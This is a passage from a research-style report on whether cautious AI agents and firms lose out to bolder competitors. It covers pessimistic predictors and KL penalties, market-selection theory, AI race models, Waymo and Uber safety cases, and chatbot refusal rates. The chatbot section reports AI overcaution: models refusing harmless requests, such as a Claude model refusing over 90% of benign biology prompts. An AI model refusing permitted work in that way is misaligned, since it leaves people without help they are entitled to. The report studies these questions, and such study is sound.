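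Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the predictor with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. The same α determines which models count as plausible here and in the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues. If the plausible models include the true model of the trusted people, an agent's divergence from the pessimistic predictor is at least as large as its divergence from those people. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent has to ask for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this predictor for a language model.

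### What tuning does to the protection

Coste and colleagues set the disagreement coefficient $c$ to 0.5 for best-of-n sampling because it performed best, though many other values did nearly as well. They also chose the KL weight that gave the best final gold score. A weight chosen this way still protects against reward errors the test can detect, but its size does not reflect errors the test misses.

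Suppose the designer in the two-prompt example tests only prompts of the first kind. The model gives the better answer 55% of the time with a KL weight of 0.42 and over 99.9% of the time with a weight of 0.1, so the designer picks 0.1. With that weight, the model gives flawed answers to prompts of the second kind 96% of the time. Cross-validation failed in the same way when the project's first ten attempts had all succeeded.

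Combining safeguards can hide errors in the reward models. With an ensemble, Coste and colleagues could cut the KL weight from 0.2 to 0.01 without lowering the gold score. But if all the reward models had shared an error with the gold model, the ensemble would not have protected against it, the lower KL weight would have given less protection, and the gold score would not have revealed it.

Cohen and colleagues found a constant penalty hard to tune even for performance. Once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, but a penalty large enough to prevent that kept the agent from learning anything. They used a fixed budget instead, which at least limits the total change. That budget would have to be about 0.15 nats for the whole conversation to keep a one-in-a-billion outcome below 1%. A designer who tunes the budget on tests where that outcome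 never occurs has no reason to keep it that low.

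## In theory, do bolder competitors drive cautious agents out?

In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that firms that don't maximize profits lose resources and eventually disappear. Other economists extended the argument to investors, reasoning that people with poor forecasts should lose money to people with better ones until only good forecasts affect prices. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis. A worst-case planner acts on a more pessimistic forecast than its best estimate. If the hypothesis is right, it should therefore lose wealth in a market, even if nobody reduces its caution.

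### Investors with wrong beliefs

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved versions of the hypothesis under three conditions: markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every future event; total income stays within fixed limits; and everyone discounts the future at the same rate. Under these conditions, if at least one trader has correct beliefs, the consumption of any trader whose forecasts stay wrong goes to zero. Attitudes to risk don't affect survival, so a very risk-averse investor who forecasts correctly survives.

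*Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, a survey by Blume and Easley (2008), illustrates this with a simple market. Each round ends in a bad state or a good one, and each state has a security that pays 1 if that state occurs. Traders have logarithmic utility, so each consumes a fixed fraction of their wealth and splits the rest between the two securities in proportion to the probabilities they assign to the states.

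Suppose the bad state has probability 0.5 and a pessimist acts as if it were 0.6. Consider the ratio of the pessimist's wealth to that of a trader who knows the true probability. A bad round multiplies this ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, because the pessimist bought more of the security that paid, and a good round multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. One round of each multiplies it by 0.96, a loss of about 2% a round. After 100 rounds, half of them bad, the ratio is $0.96^{50}$, or about 13%, of its starting value.

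The average loss per round, in logarithms, is the KL divergence of the pessimist's beliefs from the truth:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^*,P)=0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.6}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.4}\approx0.020 .$$

The traders' relative wealth in this market changes by the same formula as Bayesian posterior weights, so a trader with wrong beliefs loses wealth just as a wrong world-model loses weight in Cohen and Hutter's agent.

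A bold trader gains on a pessimist only when the bold trader's beliefs are more accurate. If the true probability of the bad state is 0.6 and the bold trader acts as if it were 0.5, the bold trader's wealth relative to the pessimist's falls to about 13% of its starting value after 100 typical rounds. If both traders are wrong, the one whose beliefs have the smaller divergence from the true probabilities wins, so here the pessimist wins whenever the true probability of the bad state is above about 0.55.

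When the true value is 0.5, the pessimist still has about a 14% chance of being ahead by luck after 100 rounds, but less than a 0.1% chance after 1,000.

Patience can also make up for wrong beliefs, because more patient traders save more. In their survey, Blume and Easley define a survival index for each trader, $\log\beta-\mathrm{KL}(P^*,P)$, where $\beta$ is the trader's discount factor, and prove that any trader whose index is below the highest vanishes. If the accurate trader's discount factor is 0.95, the pessimist survives if its own discount factor is above about 0.97.

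In a growing economy, the shape of the utility function matters too. If total income grows at rate $g$ and $\gamma$ is a trader's relative risk aversion, the index becomes

$$\log\beta-\mathrm{KL}(P^*,P)+(1-\gamma)g .$$

With 2% growth and equal patience, the pessimist with logarithmic utility ($\gamma=1$) has an advantage over an accurate trader with $\gamma=3$. The pessimist loses 0.02 from wrong beliefs, while the accurate trader loses 0.04 from the last term. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) likewise concludes that the effectively less risk-averse agent survives in a growing economy. But Blume and Easley point out that the same thing would happen in an economy without risk. A high $\gamma$ also makes people want steady consumption over time, so they save less now when they expect to be richer later.

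### Investors who use maximin

A maximin investor considers a set of distributions instead of holding a single wrong belief, and the true distribution may lie well inside that set. In *Living with ambiguity*, Condie (2008) asked whether such an investor can survive alongside an expected-utility maximizer with correct beliefs. The answer depends on whether the economy as a whole faces risk.

Suppose a maximin investor thinks the probability of the bad state could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the true probability is 0.5. If total income is the same in both states, everyone can have a riskless income. The investor then has no reason to trade, and survives without affecting prices.

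If total income is lower in the bad state, somebody has to bear the loss. A maximin investor who bears part of it is worse off in the bad state, so the least favourable probability of that state is 0.6. The investor then behaves exactly like the pessimist and loses about 2% of relative wealth a round. Full insurance avoids this but costs money. If income is a fifth higher in the good state and the other trader already owns almost everything, the security that pays in the bad state accounts for 0.545 of the two securities' combined price. A maximin investor who pays this price for a riskless income acts as if the bad state's probability were 0.545, and loses about 0.4% of relative wealth a round. At that rate, less than 2% of the investor's initial relative wealth is left after 1,000 rounds.

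Beker (2016), in *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, summarizes Condie as concluding that maximin investors survive only if the true probabilities are in the interior of the set they consider and they are completely insured. *Endogenous Aggregate Beliefs* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a market with two assets, where only the least ambiguity-averse investors affect prices in the long run.

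If the nominal model is right and the investor bears risk, relative wealth therefore shrinks at a rate equal to the radius of the KL ball. The range from 0.4 to 0.6, for example, is a KL ball of radius 0.020 around 0.5, with the nominal model as the first argument of the divergence. Shrinking the ball as data accumulate slows the decline but may not stop it. With the chi-square radius of $1.92/n$ and a record that keeps matching the truth, the losses in log relative wealth between rounds 100 and 1,000 add up to about $1.92\log 10=4.4$, which leaves the investor with about 1% of the relative wealth held at round 100.

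The comparison is a little unfair to the maximin investor because the rival knows the true probabilities. In the working paper *Survival with Ambiguity*, Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2012) object that Condie's investor may vanish because of this difference in knowledge rather than ambiguity aversion.

### Caution that leads to saving

*Survival with ambiguity* (Guerdjikova and Sciubba, 2015), the published version of their paper, assumes that everyone has the same correct beliefs. Each round's probabilities come from a model newly drawn from a known list, so nobody can learn which model will apply next. The cautious consumers follow the smooth ambiguity model. They calculate the expected value of their future under each model on the list, apply a concave function $\phi$ to each value, and average the results.

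Such a consumer behaves like an expected-utility maximizer with two distortions. Models with bad prospects get extra weight, which hurts survival. The discount factor also changes, from $\beta$ to

$$\hat\beta=\beta\,\frac{\sum_n\mu_n\phi'(y_n)}{\phi'\big(\phi^{-1}(\sum_n\mu_n\phi(y_n))\big)},$$

where $\mu_n$ is the probability of model $n$ and $y_n$ the expected value under it.

Suppose two equally likely models put the probability of the bad state at 0.4 and 0.6, and the consumer's future is worth 10 under the first and 8 under the second. With $\phi=\log$, the consumer acts as if the second model had probability 0.56. This raises the effective probability of the bad state only from 0.5 to 0.511, which costs the consumer about 0.02% a round. But the discount factor rises by 0.6%, so the consumer saves more and gains on a rival who is indifferent to ambiguity.

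Guerdjikova and Sciubba prove that consumers of this kind survive if their ambiguity aversion, $-\phi''/\phi'$, falls as they get richer and their prudence, $-\phi'''/\phi''$, is more than twice their ambiguity aversion. If total income is uncertain, they also drive out the expected-utility maximizers. For $\phi(y)=y^{1-a}/(1-a)$, these conditions reduce to $1+a>2a$, or $a<1$, so they cover moderate caution but not maximin, which is the limit as $a$ goes to infinity. Consumers whose ambiguity aversion stays constant or rises with wealth survive only if total income is certain.

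Whether caution drives an agent out therefore depends on how it changes the agent's behavior. These consumers survive because worry makes them save, a benefit that an agent doesn't get if it responds to doubt only by refusing good bets.

### Quiet times and disasters

When the bad state is rare, a cautious trader may fall behind for years before anything happens to justify the caution. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance each round. The table compares traders who hold various beliefs about this chance with one who knows it, in the same market as before.

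| Probability the trader assigns to disaster | Change in relative wealth, quiet round | Change in relative wealth, disaster | Share left after 99 quiet rounds and one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0% | −100% | 0 |
| 0.1% | +0.9% | −90% | 24% |
| 2% | −1.0% | +100% | 73% |
| 5% | −4.0% | +400% | 8% |

Doubling the disaster's true probability costs a trader far less than ignoring the disaster, but overestimating the probability fivefold costs more than underestimating it tenfold. A trader who rules the disaster out loses everything the first time it happens. But there is a 37% chance that it doesn't happen in 100 rounds, and then that trader's relative wealth grows by a factor of 2.7, which looks like proof of skill.

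Li (2022), in *Three Essays in Macroeconomics and Finance*, finds the same pattern in a model calibrated to the US economy, including the Great Depression, the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid pandemic. An ordinary Bayesian trades with a "robust" investor, who skews the prior toward pessimism, and neither can buy insurance against disasters. The robust investor's relative wealth declines gradually in normal times and jumps in disasters. Li uses the detection-error probabilities of Anderson and colleagues to limit the pessimism, and calculates that even a century of data would give the robust investor little reason to abandon the pessimistic prior.

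These rebounds may only delay a trader's exit from the market. In another chapter, Li proves that the market selection hypothesis holds for traders with logarithmic utility, whether or not markets are complete. With other preferences, the hypothesis can fail in incomplete markets. Blume and Easley describe cases in which overoptimistic traders push asset prices so high that accurate traders sensibly consume more and save too little to survive.

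### From investors to firms

An AI developer does not trade securities against its rivals each round, and nobody can collect on a bet that pays out after a catastrophe has ended the market. The theorems also describe the very long run. If a round lasts three months, the pessimist takes 25 years to fall to 13%.

Selection among firms works through retained earnings and access to capital. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) describe a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that goes against Friedman. A firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Firms that follow other rules can have a positive chance of surviving forever.

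The project from the earlier sections, which pays 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 20, shows how large the difference can be. A firm that starts with a reserve of 40 and pays out everything above that level is certain to go bankrupt eventually, after about 103 attempts on average. If it pays out nothing instead, its chance of ever going bankrupt is only 2%, though its owners wait longer for their money. The firm backs the same project every time in both cases, so it is being cautious about its reserves, not about which projects it backs.

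Selection also depends on a firm's performance relative to its actual competitors. Armen Alchian compared it in 1950 to a race that the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf. A cautious firm is safe as long as its competitors are no bolder, but a single bold entrant can put it at risk.

### Races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a winner-take-all race to build the first powerful AI. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c-s$ wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the "enmity" between teams. At $e=1$, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

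If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the solution takes a few lines. When all the teams are equally safe, one that cuts its safety by a small amount $\epsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\epsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth $se$, so the gain is $\epsilon se/\mu$. The cost is $\epsilon/n$, because the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$ and now runs an extra risk of disaster. The gain equals the cost at

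$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. Safety falls as teams or enmity increase, and rises with $\mu$, because corner-cutting helps less when capability varies more.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability or everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when $\mu=2$:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
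|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that can see a close rival does the same. More teams usually raise the risk too, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and $\mu$ is large. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At $\mu=6$ and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

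The teams would all prefer a safer race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives a team's expected payoff as

$$\frac{1}{n}S+\frac{n-1}{n}(1-e)S,$$

where $S$ is the expected safety of the winner. With five teams at full enmity and no information, $S$ is 0.4 and each team expects 0.08. If all of them were fully safe, each would expect 0.2.

In this model, the only disadvantage of safety is that a team may fall behind in the race. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds a running cost for precautions. Development takes many rounds, in which safe teams pay this cost and move at normal speed, while unsafe teams pay nothing and move faster. Only the unsafe team bears the risk of disaster, but a large prize can make that risk worth taking. Suppose two equally fast teams split a prize, a faster one takes it all, and an unsafe team loses everything with probability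 0.4. Ignoring the running costs, a team that cuts corners against a safe rival expects 0.6 of the prize instead of 0.5. If both cut corners, each expects 0.3. Against a safe rival, caution would be the better choice only if the risk were above one half.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a race of this kind, where the risk again falls on the player who takes it. The study compared how the level of risk, the players' risk preferences and the state of the race influenced their choices, and found that falling behind drove players to unsafe ones. A cautious developer that falls behind may therefore abandon its caution before bolder competitors drive it out.

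### When the harm falls on everyone

In the securities market, a disaster makes cautious traders richer relative to bold ones, but a catastrophe that hits cautious and bold firms alike gives the cautious firms no relative advantage.

Suppose five firms each choose between the usual project, worth 7 on average, and the safe option, worth 2. Each project now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 20,000 of damage, which all five firms share equally. The expected damage is 20, so each project is worth −13 to the firms as a group. But a firm that backs one bears only a fifth of its damage and expects to gain $7-4=3$ from it, which beats 2. If all five firms back projects, each expects −13 instead of the 2 it would get if they all chose the safe option.

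A firm that holds back alone gets $2-16=-14$, while each of its four rivals gets $7-16=-9$. The cautious firm is behind by 5, just as it would be without the damage. Selection depends on relative performance, so it favours the bold firms however large the damage is. If the damage destroys all five firms, the cautious one has no survival advantage over its rivals.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this argument about the race to build artificial general intelligence. In the standard theory of investment, danger is a reason to wait, because a firm that waits avoids it. In a race, a firm that waits still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes it. The damage therefore appears on both sides of the firm's choice between moving first and letting a rival move first, and cancels out. It cancels out completely only if holding back does not lower the total danger.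 In the example with five firms, holding back lowers the danger by a fifth, so a firm would hold back if the expected damage were above 25.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much this matters. In the model, three labs choose how much computing power to put into making AI more capable during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Slower development gives safety research time to reduce the danger. Racing labs get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months and lower the probability to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model's only result here is how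 the common rule compares with racing.

Shared harm explains less of the racing than the cancellation argument suggests. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Labs that discounted the future and counted only a third of the hazard, but did not compete for a prize, would accept that month if it lowered the hazard by at least 0.0075. The contest for commercial leadership must explain the rest of the racing. If Gan removes the contest first, over 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability closes. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest explains 65% of the gap, or 44% if racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%. The two forces also multiply, because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives winning three times as much relative weight.

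When one lab in the model adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, so acting alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. If every lab published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace because none could get ahead, but real releases are late and incomplete.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises steadily. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is above the threshold. Racing remains a possible equilibrium even if the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can develop.

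The racing labs share an interest in a binding agreement, but a bold investor has no reason to stop profiting from a maximin investor. Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) draws this distinction for competition in general. Some contests leave every participant worse off, and coordination can in principle end them. In others, one side's values put it at an inherent disadvantage, and its opponents want the contest to continue. Cautious agents can face both kinds. An agreement on speed would help a cautious lab in Gan's model, but it would not stop an individual customer from preferring a bolder product.

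### Customers who pay for reliability

Gan's labs earn nothing from their customers during the race, and the teams of Armstrong and colleagues have no customers. Real firms have paying customers, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition need not reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. In the example with five firms, the cautious firm needs only 5 more in revenue than its rivals to close the gap. A customer who loses more than 5 when a bold firm's product fails would be willing to pay that much extra.

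Liability could have the same effect. A firm that bears more than a quarter of the expected damage would no longer find the project attractive, since $7-0.25\times20=2$. But a firm can't pay more than it owns. A firm with assets below 5,000 would still back the project even if it were liable for the whole 20,000, because its expected payment would be less than 5.

According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), labs may have a profit motive to make AI safe if the market demands it or they fear costly regulation, but fierce competition is likely to distort the calculation. Customers also notice some failures more easily than others. They soon notice an assistant that gets one invoice in twenty wrong, but they may never see a disastrous failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, so they have little reason to pay extra for a product that avoids it. Even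 a well-informed customer has little reason to pay extra when most of the damage would fall on other people.

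## Has commercial pressure made deployed systems less cautious?

Robotaxis and chatbots are the cautious machines that ordinary customers have used. Their histories show what firms have done when a level of caution turned out to be expensive. These histories don't test maximin, because there is no public evidence that any of these systems plans over a formal uncertainty set.

All of these systems have to decide when a possible danger justifies stopping. Suppose a needless stop costs $c$, a missed danger costs $L$, and the danger is real with probability $p$. Stopping is the better choice when $pL>(1-p)c$, or

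$$p>\frac{c}{c+L}.$$

If $c$ is 1 and $L$ is 999, the system should stop whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 1,000. A firm that pays for every needless stop but for only a tenth of the damage would wait until the probability was about 1 in 100. It would then have fewer false alarms but miss more dangers. A firm can also reduce false alarms without missing more dangers by using a better detector. A car that stops less often, or a chatbot that refuses less often, may therefore be less cautious or may be better at detecting danger. To find out which, one has to know how many dangers it misses.

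### Waymo's assertive driving

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, carries paying passengers in driverless cars. These cars used to be exceptionally polite. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that a Waymo reaching a stop sign at the same time as another car would let the other go first. One regular passenger avoided taking Waymos downtown after sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. Such caution is a mild form of the freezing robot problem, and it lost the company rides.

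By late 2025 the cars were driving differently. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco. He also said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. Behind a stopped delivery truck, for example, a driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but shouldn't obstruct the road either. Waymo's cars now cross the line to get past, as most people would. The passenger who had avoided downtown trips now takes them.

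The same article reports several apparent violations. Police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo in September 2025 after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Another Waymo changed lanes without signalling, and a resident had heard from a friend about one that rolled through a stop. Waymo says that it designs its cars to stop fully. In a WUKY radio interview, *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, Bindley said that the company had deliberately made the cars more assertive but had not set out to make them bend rules. These reports are anecdotes and don't include the number of violations per mile before and after the change. California police could not ticket a car without a driver at the time, so Waymo faced no fine for an illegal U-turn, but that law was about to change.

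The evidence about motive is unusually good here because a manager gave the reasons for the change on the record. One was growth. The other was that over-cautious cars disrupt traffic for everyone else on the road, and a regulator might have asked for the same change.

By Waymo's own analysis (2026), its driverless cars had 841 fewer crashes that caused injury than human drivers would have had over the same 270 million miles, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Crashes with serious injuries were down by 95%. The analysis covers driving in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026.

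The earlier figure in Bindley's article was 91% fewer serious crashes, when the cars had driven about 100 million miles. If the two percentages are cumulative and use the same benchmark, the cars had about 97% fewer serious crashes over the next 170 million miles than human drivers would have had. They drove most of those miles after they became more assertive, so there is no sign that serious crashes became more common. But serious crashes are rare, and the routes changed as the service grew. Waymo also improved its software in other ways at the same time, and less assertive cars with the same improvements might have had even fewer serious crashes.

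### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo's regulatory troubles in 2026 concern unusual situations, which an average over millions of miles can hide. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a recall query in November into 2,895 cars. The defect can make a car pass a school bus with flashing red lights after slowing or stopping for it. Waymo had recalled more than 3,000 cars for this defect in December 2025 and said it had finished installing the software fix the month before, but most of the incidents happened after that. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one of the Austin violations, the car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing.

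Waymo declined a request from school officials to limit its driving near schools while students were getting on and off buses, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). The company says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March. Agreeing to the request would have meant giving up some rides at fixed hours to guard against a known fault, so the refusal shows some reluctance to lose business for extra caution. It reveals less about the cause of the fault, which in at least one incident involved a remote human assistant misidentifying the bus.

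In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The company restricted freeway driving for a time, then resumed it. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. None of them led to a collision or an injury.

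California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety", based on cars repeatedly driving into active construction zones. Another factor was a car that tried to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars weave across all lanes to slow traffic. This was the second halt to freeway rides in the state that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

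*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets to evaluate its performance. Waymo then issued two recalls on the same day, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned closed lanes, and the remedy was to remove freeway driving altogether for now. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo was still working on a fix at the end of November.

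None of these reports links the failures to the more assertive driving. The June recall was for software that failed to recognise closures, and a car that doesn't recognise a closed lane may enter it even if it drives less assertively. Hogan similarly observes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the cars handle normal roads well but get into trouble when something unexpected happens.

Commercial pressure may have contributed to the decision to put the cars back on freeways before they could reliably recognise closures, but no source documents the reasons for it. The ban is evidence that caution can also increase. A regulator acted on incidents in which nobody was hurt, and the company stopped freeway rides even in states where no order required it.

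### Uber's suppressed braking

Uber's engineers weakened a safeguard in the company's self-driving test cars because it raised false alarms. On 18 March 2018, one of the test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash in detail.

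The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her movements, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It therefore did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

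The car hit the woman at about 39 mph. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking sharper than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software began what Uber called "action suppression", holding back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, without alerting the human operator. If the danger remained, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. If it would not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually.

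Uber said it introduced the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. In terms of the formula above, Uber raised the probability of danger at which the car would brake hard. It relied on the operator to catch what the car missed, but the operator was streaming a video on a phone.

Rough arithmetic from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from impact when the software recognised the emergency. By the same arithmetic, braking from that moment within Uber's limits would have lowered the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph, because the limit on sudden changes made the braking force build up slowly. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would have lowered it to about 17 mph. The limits on harsh braking therefore removed more protection than the one-second delay did. Before the software recognised the emergency,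 it had also tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. It accepted that a momentary delay may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but criticized Uber for removing several safeguards together. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radars. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

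Business Insider gave another account of the motive, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. Insiders alleged that Uber turned off emergency braking partly because senior leaders wanted to impress its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, with a smooth demonstration ride planned for around April 2018. The allegation is compatible with Uber's own explanation, since false alarms would have made the ride unpleasant. If it is true, the pressure came from managers who wanted their project to look good, before any customer had compared Uber's cars with a less cautious rival's.

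Uber's motive for making its test cars less cautious is less clear than the effect of that choice or its later reversal. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's emergency braking on, having changed the frequency of its own radars so that the two systems no longer interfered. It also phased out action suppression and allowed the car to brake hard even when that would only soften a crash. At least one obstacle to caution, the radar interference, had therefore been a solvable engineering problem.

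### Chatbots that refuse less

A chatbot is over-cautious when it refuses a harmless request that looks dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. These refusals come from safety training and separate filters, not from the pessimism about rewards described earlier. Developers have said openly that such refusals are a problem. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier versions had often refused unnecessarily. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic treats over-caution as a risk just as real as harmfulness.

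Some models refuse much less than their predecessors. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to judge texts from the point of view of someone in a given social group. Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 87% of the time when asked whether a text was offensive. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 refused 23% of the time, and later models in that series almost never did. The Chinese Qwen models also reached near-zero rates, but new generations of Google's Gemma still refused.

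Whether newer models refuse less often depends on the test. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured refusals on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, and found that over-refusal rose slightly between small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, from 6.6% to 8.6%. It concludes that refusal rates differ more between model families than between generations of the same family, and attributes this to each developer's safety training. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. That study rated how harmful the models' answers were, so fewer refusals there doesn't necessarily mean fewer refusals of harmless requests.

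Recent figures vary even more widely. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) screened six models in August 2026 with XSTest and FalseReject, two sets of harmless requests that look unsafe. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on harmless requests from biological research.

| Test | Models | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 0.4% to 2.8% |
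| FalseReject | The same six | 15.2% to 45.2% |
| Benign biology research | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.7% |
| Benign biology research | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% |

Developers have nearly eliminated refusals on XSTest, a 2023 test, but the same models refuse many of the requests in FalseReject. Public tests may have given developers a reason to fix the kinds of false alarm that the tests measure. The biology figures are imprecise because they come from only 12 prompts, each tried five times, but the difference between the two Claude models is still clear. Jordan also reports that an input filter blocked 10.4% of the screening prompts sent to Claude Opus 5. Some of those prompts were controversial or harmful, so this figure is not a false-alarm rate.

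A cautious developer has the most to lose to bolder ones in biology. In the standard wording, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97% of all the prompts in *RefusalBench*, including the less innocent ones, while Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1%. A biologist whose harmless question Claude refused could have got an answer from another model. However, the comparison depends on the wording, and Nova Pro refused 87% with one of the alternatives.

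Anthropic has since loosened its biology filters. Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, has classifiers that look for dangerous biology requests and pass them to a weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut these interventions by about 85% to reduce false positives. Anthropic kept the restrictions on work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. 凤凰网's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026) attributes the figure to Anthropic's own tests and adds that requests for professional biology research and drug development also stay restricted.

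An 85% cut may not mean a large loss of caution. Suppose the old filter stopped 1,000 harmless questions and 99 out of 100 dangerous ones. A more accurate classifier might stop 150 harmless questions and still catch 99 dangerous ones. Simply raising the old classifier's threshold would also stop fewer harmless questions, but it might catch only 80 dangerous ones. Anthropic says that it adjusted the classifiers to separate the two kinds of question more accurately, but the 85% figure is consistent with either change. The company kept its restrictions where a mistake could do the most damage, much as Hill's rule requires more confidence when the stakes are higher.

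These figures show that developers respond to the problems false alarms cause, but not that competition was the reason. A developer with no rivals would also want its product to answer harmless questions.

### Firms that accepted a cost

Some developers have recently given up performance or time for safety. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

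The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model far more capable at hacking than the last one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) reports that on 3 December the new model still led those with publicly available weights on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's choice is evidence that a firm under strong competition will give up some capability for caution, but it gave up little, and the added protection is probably modest.

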